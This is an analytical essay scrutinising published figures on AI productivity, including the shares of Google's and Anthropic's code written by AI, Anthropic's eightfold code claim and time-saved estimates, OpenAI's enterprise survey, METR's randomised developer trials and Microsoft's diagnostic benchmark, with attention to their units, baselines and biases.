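Google's executives have published a separate series of figures, which journalists quote far more often. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, gave the first in remarks to investors (Pichai (2024)) and updated it in answer to a question on the *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, gave the next two on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Pichai then announced a figure of 75 percent in Google's *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026).

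| Date | Speaker | Share | What the share describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai | over 25% | new code that AI generated and engineers accepted |
| April 2025 | Pichai | well over 30% | checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" |
| October 2025 | Ashkenazi | nearly 50% | all code |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | about 50% | code written by "coding agents" |
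| April 2026 | Pichai | 75% | new code that AI generated and engineers approved |

None of the five statements specifies the unit, which could be characters, lines or whole changes to a program, or lists the tools that count as AI. The wording also changes between statements in ways that could affect the number. If a developer submits 100 lines of which AI suggested 10, AI generated 10 percent of the code, but all 100 lines are part of a change that "involves" an AI suggestion. Pichai's April 2025 remarks were unscripted, and he may not have intended a new definition.

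The February 2026 wording is similarly unclear. A coding agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself, such as finding a bug, editing the files and running the tests. If agents alone wrote half of Google's code, all AI tools together wrote more than half, and the share had grown since October. If Ashkenazi meant AI tools in general, the share had hardly changed.

The early figures look like the engineers' measure with pastes included. Pichai said "more than a quarter" four months after the engineers published a figure of 50 percent that excluded pastes, and "well over 30%" a month after they measured 28.7 percent with pastes included. His second figure could be slightly higher because it counts other AI tools, since the 28.7 percent covers code completion.

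The later figures are harder to reconcile with a definition that counts pasted text in the total. In March 2025, 59 percent of the text was pasted, so even if AI had replaced every character that developers typed, its share would have been only 41 percent. To reach 75 percent, pasted text would have had to fall to a quarter of the total or less. That could have happened, because agents edit files directly and leave developers with less to copy and paste. Google could also have changed the unit or the denominator. The rise from 25 to 75 percent surely reflects a large change in how Google's engineers work, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from a change in measurement.

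Google may stop publishing the share of its code written by AI. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Pichai now considers the percentage less relevant and that Google tracks productivity and quality instead. Those are better measures, provided that Google publishes how it defines them along with the results.

### Anthropic's 90 percent

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. About seven months later, in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. News articles reported that answer, but when Benioff asked in the same interview whether the model was really writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams,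 though "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, checked the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He drew on Amodei's public statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. His estimate depends on which code is in the total:

- On a minority of teams, AI wrote about 90 percent of merged lines, meaning lines that become part of a shared codebase.
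- Across the whole company, AI wrote much less of the merged code, perhaps 50 percent.
- If the total includes any code that was at all useful, such as a script that someone runs once and throws away, AI's share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had not come true in its ordinary sense, because people usually mean merged code when they talk about how much code a programmer writes. His 50 percent figure is an informed guess from outside the company. He asked Anthropic to publish an official number and explain how it was measured.

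Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging as of May. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share had been in the low single digits. In a footnote, the company explains that the 90 percent or more its leaders have cited includes scripts and experimental code, whereas the 80 percent covers only lines merged to production. Greenblatt had drawn much the same distinction.

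The footnote also describes 80 percent as conservative, because Anthropic's system for tracing who wrote a line misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from older automatic code generators. If Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines, automatic generators produced 10 and people typed 10, Claude's share would be 80 percent of all lines but 89 percent (80 out of 90) of the lines written by either Claude or a person. Anthropic doesn't publish the split, so the share that people typed could be anywhere below 20 percent.

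Even so, this disclosure is better than anything in Google's public series because it gives a unit and a denominator and explains why another figure from the same company is higher.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic is less careful with another number, for which it gives two different baselines. In the introduction to *When AI builds itself*, the company writes that its engineers ship on average 8 times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Further down, it writes that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

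The multiple of 8 can't be exactly right against both 2024 and a baseline that includes 2025, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the values from Anthropic's chart. With the 2021–2024 level set at 1, output per engineer was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8.0 in the second. The multiple is therefore correct against 2024 and must be lower if the baseline includes 2025.

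How much lower depends on the first three quarters of 2025, which presumably fell between 1 and 2.5. The chart starts in the second quarter of 2021, so the longer baseline covers 19 quarters, of which 15 were at about 1. If output stayed at 1 until the autumn of 2025, the average is

(15 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2.5) ÷ 19 = 1.08

and the multiple is 8 ÷ 1.08, or 7.4. If output had already reached 2.5 at the start of 2025, the average is 1.32 and the multiple is 6.1. A steady climb through the year gives 6.7.

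| Baseline | Level (2021–2024 = 1) | Second quarter of 2026 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 2021–2025 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

These averages weight every quarter equally. Anthropic had far more engineers in 2025 than in 2021, so an average over engineers would give 2025 more weight and lower the multiple further. The slip is probably an editing mistake, and there was an increase either way. But neither version of the sentence shows that most of the increase happened within the two latest quarters.

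The average also depends on its denominator, which Kwa notes is active contributors, meaning everyone who has written code for Anthropic in the past twelve months. Salespeople who start making small changes with Claude's help would enlarge the denominator and lower the average, while the average would rise if occasional contributors have stopped, though Kwa thinks neither effect is large. Anthropic writes of "the typical engineer", but the figure is a mean, and a few people who run many agents at once could raise it well above what most of their colleagues produce.

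Anthropic's two figures can be checked against each other. If output per person is 8 times the old level and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the other 20 percent is 1.6 times everything an engineer used to merge (8 × 0.2). People and automatic generators would then be producing more code than they did before Claude. That is hard to believe, since one Anthropic employee said in the spring that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Anthropic writes "more than 80%", and if the true share were 87.5 percent, the remainder would equal the old output. Claude's real share is probably well above 80 percent, as the company's footnote suggests.

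### Why a share does not measure productivity

If a company publishes only the share of its code written by AI, readers can't tell whether its total output has grown. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 while AI writes the other 80. AI's share is then 80 percent, and output is unchanged. If the engineer instead still writes 100 lines and AI adds 400, AI's share is also 80 percent, but output has grown fivefold.

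The first engineer may have gained time for other work or may spend that time checking what the AI wrote. Chandra and Tabachnyk observed in 2024 that programmers were increasingly becoming reviewers, and that Google had to weigh the effort of reviewing suggestions against their value. Anthropic has since found that human review has become a bottleneck, because engineers can't read code as fast as Claude produces it.

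A company can also raise AI's share of code without making the AI better at programming. When Tabachnyk and colleagues changed how Google's tool stored and reused its suggestions, it responded faster and showed more suggestions, and developers accepted more of them. AI's share of code rose by 41 percent in relative terms. Developers presumably found the faster tool more useful, but the increase doesn't mean they became 41 percent more productive.

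The same engineers call the share a "proxy" for productivity. They tried to measure productivity separately for another tool, Transform Code, which edits existing code in response to a written request. They compared about 36,000 Google developers who started using it during 2024 with 18,000 who had not by December. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the first group's output after adoption and subtracts the change in the second group's output over the same months. They estimated that adopters submitted 17.5 percent more finished changes per month than they would have without the tool (95 percent confidence interval, 15.9 to 19.0).

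That estimate has a baseline, which the code shares lack, but it also has weaknesses. Developers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. The effect was largest in the first two months, so novelty may have contributed. The time developers spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, did not measurably fall, so adopters may have submitted more changes partly by spending more time coding.

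Readers also can't use the 17.5 percent figure to convert Google's code share into productivity, because it is for Transform Code, while the 28.7 and 70.6 percent figures are for code completion. Tabachnyk and colleagues explain that they couldn't have studied code completion this way, because it runs automatically and developers don't adopt it one by one.

The volume of code is no better a guide to productivity than the share written by AI. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that GitHub recorded about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the 2025 rate, but few people would conclude that programmers had become 14 times as productive.

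Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI really wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI lets people produce large amounts of code with very little value. A reader disagreed in the comments about the value of the additional code, arguing that good teams check code before merging it, so a productivity gain of less than 4 times would be surprising if AI wrote 90 percent of what they merged.

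Some AI-written code is clearly valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one kind of error by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that would not otherwise have been done, so they added to the company's output but did not save four years of anyone's work.

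The evidence on code quality is weaker. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended programming tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, but another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The company also writes that many employees consider Claude's code about as good as human code, while acknowledging that not all staff agree. A highlighted summary of the same passage states the parity as fact and omits the disagreement.

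### From code to research output

In July 2026 Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research at Anthropic. Kwa's starting point is that researchers also read, think, design experiments and talk to colleagues, so their output depends on code and on everything else they do. The simplest model of this kind is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for production that needs more than one input:

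output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before they had AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the middle of the answers that people gave when asked. If code rises to 8 times its old level and other work stays the same, then

output = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

So eight times as much code gives 2.83 times as much research. Kwa calls the 2.83 figure "researcher uplift", meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

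The answer is sensitive to the assumption that researchers used to spend half their time on code. The same formula gives 1.87 if the share was 30 percent and 4.29 if it was 70 percent. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about this share but keeps it fixed throughout.

By contrast, the estimate depends surprisingly little on how easily code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time from coding to whatever was holding them up. To have produced 8 times as much code, they would then need AI to have made them far faster at coding, about 23 times as fast in one of Kwa's examples. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5 times would be enough. Across this range, the estimate only moves from 2.75 to 2.91. It assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but Kwa admits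 that some may write more code than they should because AI has made it fun.

Kwa then allows for AI probably helping most with the code that matters least. In one version, researchers split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code before they had AI. AI then speeds up the low-stakes coding by a factor of 23 and the high-stakes coding by a factor of less than 3, which raises output to 2.49 times the old level. Other plausible splits give 2.33 to 2.66 times.

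All of these estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equivalent to a line in 2024. Kwa doubts this for two main reasons. First, AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, those who could use AI wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Second, people ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code.

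The square-root formula shows the effect of these discounts. The table's row on barely useful code assumes, for illustration, that half of the new total is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code.

| Adjustment | Equivalent increase in code | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 2.83 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 | 2.09 |
| Half the code is worth a tenth as much | 4.4 | 2.10 |
| Both | 2.4 | 1.55 |

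When researchers spend half their time on code, their output doubles if useful code rises fourfold. The claim that AI has at least doubled research output therefore holds if at least half of the eightfold increase in code is real. Kwa thinks it probably is. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when code output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise to 8 times. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

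Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, for which the formula gives an output of about 1.6. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

The central estimate looks somewhat high for the evidence behind it. It is in the middle of the range that Kwa calculated before allowing for longer code, and that allowance lowers the range to 1.84 to 2.08. But Kwa also assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

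Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also cites a poll in which the median researcher reported a fourfold gain, and adds that the true gain was probably somewhat lower. The introduction gives the eightfold figure without this warning, which appears much later.

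For its overall progress in AI, Anthropic claims much less. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks that Kwa quotes, the company wrote that the acceleration due to AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. This can be true even if researchers' output has more than doubled, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Greenblatt:

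overall progress = researcher output^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays fixed, a researcher multiple of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 makes it 1.66 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a multiple of about 3.5. An eightfold increase in code can therefore go with progress that is less than twice as fast. Anthropic has not published how it arrived at "well short of" a doubling, so outsiders cannot tell whether its reasoning was similar.

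## Time saved by AI at work

Most office work has no obvious equivalent of a line of code, so AI companies usually tell customers how much time their tools save. Time saved is a difference:

time saved = time the task would have taken without AI − time it took with AI

A worker can time a task done with AI, but the time it would have taken without AI (the counterfactual) has to be estimated. Someone who has just written a report with AI can't write it again as if for the first time. AI companies have used their own models to estimate the counterfactual and have also asked workers. Researchers have run randomised trials, in which chance decides which tasks people do without AI. The results range from tasks taking 80 percent less time with AI to taking 19 percent more.

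### The model's estimate

For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations from the company's chat service. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80 percent. News reports described this as a cut from 90 minutes to 18, which is a fair summary, though Anthropic doesn't give the 18-minute figure itself.

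Both times are Claude's estimates, made in response to separate prompts. The first is how many hours a competent professional would need with the right skills, background information and tools. The second is how many minutes the user had spent, which Claude was told to judge by such things as the number of messages and realistic typing and reading speeds.

The two prompts describe different people. Suppose a shop owner drafts a contract with Claude in 20 minutes. A lawyer might have needed two hours, while the owner might have needed two days or given up. The lawyer's time is a reasonable guide to what the contract would have cost to buy, but not to how much time the owner saved. Many conversations weren't for work, either. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classed only 46 percent of conversations on the same service as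 work and the rest as coursework or personal.

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. It reworded the question of how long tasks would take without AI and compared Claude's answers across 1,800 conversations. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the answers are stable, though they could still be wrong. It also gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, for which developers had recorded how long they expected each task to take and how long it took.

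| Who estimated | Correlation of rank order | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| The developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders tasks by length, while the other correlation also reflects how much longer one task is than another. Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as "only slightly worse" than the developers' own fits the rank correlation better. The developers also knew the code, whereas Claude saw only a short description.

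Neither correlation shows whether the estimates are too high overall, because both would be the same if Claude had doubled every time estimate. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate, especially for short tasks. If a task takes 45 minutes without AI instead of 90, finishing it in 18 saves 60 percent of the time, not 80 percent. The check covered only software, and Anthropic reports no similar check of the minutes users spent with Claude.

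Work done after the chat is a larger problem. Claude was instructed to allow for relevant work outside the chat, but it could only guess how much there was. In one example, users took 11 minutes to complete curriculum development tasks that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours without AI. A teacher would presumably still have to read the result, correct it and fit it to a class. On the average figures, 30 minutes of such work would reduce the saving from 80 percent to 47 percent, and 72 minutes would eliminate it.

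Anthropic says that its estimates might be too high for this reason. It also notes that earlier randomised trials typically found smaller savings, of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases a loss. Tom's Hardware's *Research commissioned by OpenAI and Anthropic claims that workers are more efficient* accuses the company of burying the caveat in its text, but a version of it appears in the overview at the top. The article also calls the study an "internal survey", although Anthropic analysed conversations and did not survey anyone.

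Coding agents make it harder to estimate the time people spend working with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies Anthropic's ratio to transcripts of such agents. When a user's agent starts another agent, the instructions it sends can be mistaken for messages that a person typed. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes of this kind.

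### From minutes to economic growth

Anthropic used Claude's estimates to project that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade if the whole economy adopted them. That would roughly double the recent rate. Two months later, Anthropic revised the projection to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. Claude rated its own work as successful in 67 percent of chats and 49 percent of requests through the API, which other companies' software uses. When Anthropic multiplied each task's saving by its success rate, the projection fell from 1.8 points to 1.2 for chats and 1.0 for the API.

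The adjustment treats a failed attempt as saving no time, but a failed attempt can also waste time. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, each would take 90 minutes by hand. Claude completes 67 of them in 18 minutes each. For the other 33, the user spends 18 minutes with Claude and then 90 doing the work by hand. The average is 48 minutes per task, a saving of 47 percent. Ignoring the wasted minutes would give 54 percent. Real users can often salvage part of a failed attempt, so the true saving is probably between these two figures.

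Anthropic also allowed for tasks that hold up the rest of a job. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as long in the classroom. If a job's tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the projection falls to 0.8 points for chats and 0.6 for the API after both corrections. If workers can easily shift to the tasks AI speeds up, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 before any correction for failure.

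In the January edition, Anthropic reports that a new sample of a million chats replicates the original 1.8 points. According to a footnote, it counted only types of task that made up at least 0.02 percent of the sample, and chose this cut-off because it reproduces the earlier result. Including the rarer tasks would nearly triple the projection, to about 5 points. The cut-off is defensible, since a privacy rule had excluded tasks below 0.015 percent from the earlier, smaller sample. But a match obtained this way does not independently confirm the earlier result.

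The estimated time the average task would take without AI also rose, from 1.4 hours in November to 3.1 hours in January. The November study took the median for each type of task, which limits the influence of very long tasks, while the January figure seems to be a plain average over conversations. The increase therefore doesn't show that people had begun to bring Claude longer tasks.

### The worker's estimate

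OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) draws on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies that use its products. Users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes "per active day". Data scientists, engineers and communications staff reported saving 60 to 80 minutes.

An active day is presumably one on which the person uses ChatGPT. Someone who saves 50 minutes on each of two active days saves 100 minutes a week, whereas saving 50 minutes on all five working days would total 250. OpenAI omits the word "active" from the summary of *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) and from its announcement of the report. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) also omits it, uses the top of the range, and presents what workers reported as OpenAI's finding.

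OpenAI doesn't publish the survey question, the response rate or any comparison group. Its *Impact survey template* (2025), a questionnaire for customers to use, asks employees how many hours a week they estimate ChatGPT helps them "save on work-related tasks". Employees can choose 0, less than 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 10 or more than 10 hours, or say that ChatGPT has increased their time. The charts in the enterprise report use the same five bands, so the 9,000 workers probably answered this question or a similar one.

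If workers answered in weekly bands, the published range is surprisingly precise. Someone who ticks "2–5 hours" and works five days a week could be saving 24 to 60 minutes a day, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it converted weekly bands into minutes per active day. The charts also have no group for people who lost time, so readers can't tell whether anyone gave that answer. Asking how much ChatGPT helps, without first establishing that it does, may also encourage optimistic answers.

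OpenAI reports that workers who save more than 10 hours a week use eight times as many credits, its measure of usage, as those who save none. It says that gains increase with heavier use. But people whose jobs suit ChatGPT would use it more and save more time, so an employer can't assume that pushing everyone else to use it more would save them as much time.

Anthropic asked a better question in its staff poll. In March 2026, 130 employees from its research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median researcher reported a fourfold gain. Anthropic expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the definition, and because METR's research had found that developers can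 overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even a careful answer of "4 times" doesn't show how much the company gains. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a similar figure in the model's system card. On one straightforward reading of that figure, AI would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for every hour they work now. Individual answers don't imply a gain that large for the company, because even a much faster researcher may have to wait for computing power or a colleague's decision.

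One answer can also noticeably change the average of a small poll. A reader commenting on the essay's LessWrong version quotes an earlier survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, in which estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a mean of 152. The reader compared that mean, equivalent to 2.52 times the output, with the 4 times reported for Mythos, and concluded that Mythos was 59 percent better for productivity. Removing one answer of 700 percent would lower the mean to about 115, so 16 answers can't support such a precise comparison.

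### The randomised trial

METR ran the best-known trial of AI's effect on working time between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because the assignment was random, the tasks without AI provide an estimate of how long the others would have taken without it. According to METR (2026), which restates the result, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer.

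The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20 percent must believe the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. Workers can look up how long they spent, but they have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, and these developers overestimated it. Anyone answering OpenAI's or Anthropic's questions could make the same mistake, though people who have used AI longer may estimate better.

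The 19 percent figure is now dated. It comes from a small group of experts working on code they knew well with tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
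| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the newer results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

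A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has nine ordinary tasks of 5 hours each, which AI shortens by 4 percent, and one 20-hour task that AI can do in 2. All ten would take 65 hours by hand and about 45 with AI, a saving of 30 percent. If the developer keeps the big task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 4 percent. Randomly assigning the other nine tasks to be done with or without AI still gives a valid estimate for those tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's job.

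Other problems arose after the assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Those who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. That is likely, but developers' reluctance shows how much they expect AI to help, and the early 2025 trial showed that such expectations can be wrong. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), deliberately used values that favour high speedups, to explore how much the selection might hide. The resulting speedup was about 20 percent, which its author doesn't offer as a best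 guess.

The surveys, the conversation study and the trials are easier to compare as output per hour, with work without AI set at 1.

| Source of the estimate | Reported result | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, on chat tasks | 80% less time | 5.0 |
| Anthropic's research staff | 4 times the output | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise users | 40–60 minutes saved per active day | 1.08 to 1.13 |
| METR, early 2025 | 19% more time | 0.84 |
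| METR, late 2025 | 4% to 18% less time | 1.04 to 1.22 |

The ChatGPT row is based on an assumed eight-hour day and covers everything a person does in it, including meetings. Claude's estimate covers only the tasks people brought to it. A worker who spends 15 minutes with AI on tasks that would have taken 75 minutes without it saves 80 percent of the time on those tasks but one hour of the whole day, so the two companies' figures are compatible.

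### Work that nobody would have done

People change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. Suppose an analyst has to write a report that takes 5 hours by hand and 2 with AI. She also uses AI to make six extra charts, at half an hour each. Each chart would have taken 4 hours by hand, so she wouldn't have made them without AI.

| Task | By hand | With AI | "Hours saved" | Effect on her week |
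|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 5 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 3 hours freed |
| Six extra charts | 24 hours | 3 hours | 21 | 3 hours spent |
| Total | 29 hours | 5 hours | 24 | none |

The usual formula gives 24 hours saved, or 83 percent, but the analyst's workday is no shorter than before. The correct baseline for the charts is zero hours, because she would not have made them without AI.

If the analyst chose sensibly, the charts are still worth at least the 3 hours she spent on them but less than 24, or she would have made them by hand. Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum value for code that people write only because AI makes it easy. The economist Tom Cunningham calls such work "Cadillac tasks". A company could fairly describe the charts as extra output, but calling them 21 hours saved would exaggerate their value.

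Anthropic's conversation study has this problem because its baseline for every task is the full time a professional would need. In the January data, Claude estimated that users could have completed only 82 percent of software requests on their own. For the other 18 percent, many users would have had to hire someone, learn a new skill or do without.

OpenAI's survey may also lack a clear baseline. Three quarters of users told the company that they could now do tasks they couldn't do before. Someone who builds their first spreadsheet macro with ChatGPT could report the time saved as the hours an expert would have needed, the days they would have needed themselves, or nothing, and OpenAI's template has no instructions on which to choose.

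Anthropic's staff poll avoids much of the problem by asking about projects people would have worked on anyway. METR's design also helps, because developers had to specify each task before they knew whether they could use AI. The solution is only partial, because some developers said having agents had changed the kinds of task they attempted.

### The case against waiting for trials

AI companies could defend their reliance on estimates by arguing that trials are slow and soon out of date. Anthropic comes close to this argument. It says that trials and tests cover narrow sets of problems, while conversations show how people use AI across the economy, and it suggests that earlier trials may have found smaller savings because they tested older models. METR's experience supports the point about speed. It began its second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then,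 it already believed that developers were gaining more from AI than its early 2025 estimates suggested.

Asked about critical studies, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told Bloomberg that they "never quite line up with what we see in practice", as Tom's Hardware reports. One of those studies, from MIT, found that 95 percent of organisations got no return on their investment in AI products. That finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's survey, since workers can save time without their employer earning more.

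Estimates from conversations are quick and inexpensive to produce, and they may be good enough to show whether time savings are growing if the method stays the same. They can't replace observation of what people do after they close the chat. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that the company couldn't see Claude's impact outside user sessions. The company has started to survey users and link their answers to their usage, with about 9,700 people in the first linked sample. The sample leaves out infrequent users and isn't representative of the population, and the survey relies on people's own accounts of their work instead of measuring it.

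Trials can also be faster than METR's. Google's experiment with two versions of its code completion tool had a result after two weeks, and nobody had to give up AI. An AI company could test each new model this way on its customers' real tasks, measuring the time to a finished and checked result. It would learn how much time the new model saves compared with the old one, which customers also need to know when deciding whether to upgrade.

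## Scores that compare AI models with people and with each other

When a person and an AI model attempt the same task, the person's result shows how the work goes without AI. But whoever runs the test chooses the tasks, the people and the conditions, and those choices can reverse the result. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than its human researchers in 64 percent of cases. In a second set of cases, reported in a footnote, Anthropic's models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

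### Good and bad research decisions

Anthropic took the cases from real sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, showed several Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

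At these moments the model only had to beat a choice that had already turned out badly. Anthropic says in the main text that "this isn't a like-for-like comparison between model and human judgement". It uses the researchers' choices as a fixed baseline for comparing its models with each other. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, against 64 percent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The figures can support a comparison between the two models, since both were measured against the same poor choices.

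The second set consists of 127 moments at which the researcher's next move was already strong, so it favours the researchers about as heavily as the first set favours the models. The models did better in 20 percent of these moments. The other 80 percent may include ties as well as losses, because a model that suggested the same strong move as the researcher could not do better. Anthropic doesn't say how often that happened.

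Neither figure shows how often Mythos Preview would beat a researcher in an ordinary week, because that depends on how often researchers go astray. The footnote gives a single figure for all the models. If it also holds for Mythos Preview, and every decision is either a detour or a strong move, then

overall rate = 64% × share of detours + 20% × share of strong moves

If one in ten of the researchers' decisions is a detour, the model has the better idea 24 percent of the time, and if half are, 42 percent. The rate passes 50 percent only when more than two thirds of the decisions are detours.

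Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased. A judge that always chose Claude's suggestions would have chosen them in both sets, so the low figure rules out that bias. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because the judge had information that the researcher's step led to a detour, and Anthropic doesn't mention testing the model's suggestion, which might have led to another. The researchers were also working with Claude at the time, so an older model may have influenced some of the "human" choices.

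Anthropic disclosed everything a reader needs to avoid the obvious mistake. Putting the two percentages next to each other would have been clearer, because the 64 percent is easy to quote alone and few people read footnotes.

### Doctors without their usual resources

Microsoft's best-known medical result depends on which doctors took the test and what they were allowed to use. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test. The doctor or AI system starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. One language model responds using the full case file, and another grades the diagnosis on a scale that physicians wrote.

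Microsoft's system makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading theory and another of whom objects to expensive tests. In its most accurate setting, the system diagnosed 85.5 percent of the cases correctly. The 21 physicians tested averaged 19.9 percent.

The physicians worked in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. The physicians attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the 85.5 percent score covers all 304. This mismatch did not help Microsoft, because the AI systems tended to do slightly better on the 56.

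A more serious objection, which Nori and colleagues also raise, is that Microsoft told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. Doctors normally look things up, ask colleagues and refer difficult patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues say they banned outside sources because the published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries, so they would have been testing the doctors and an AI tool together.

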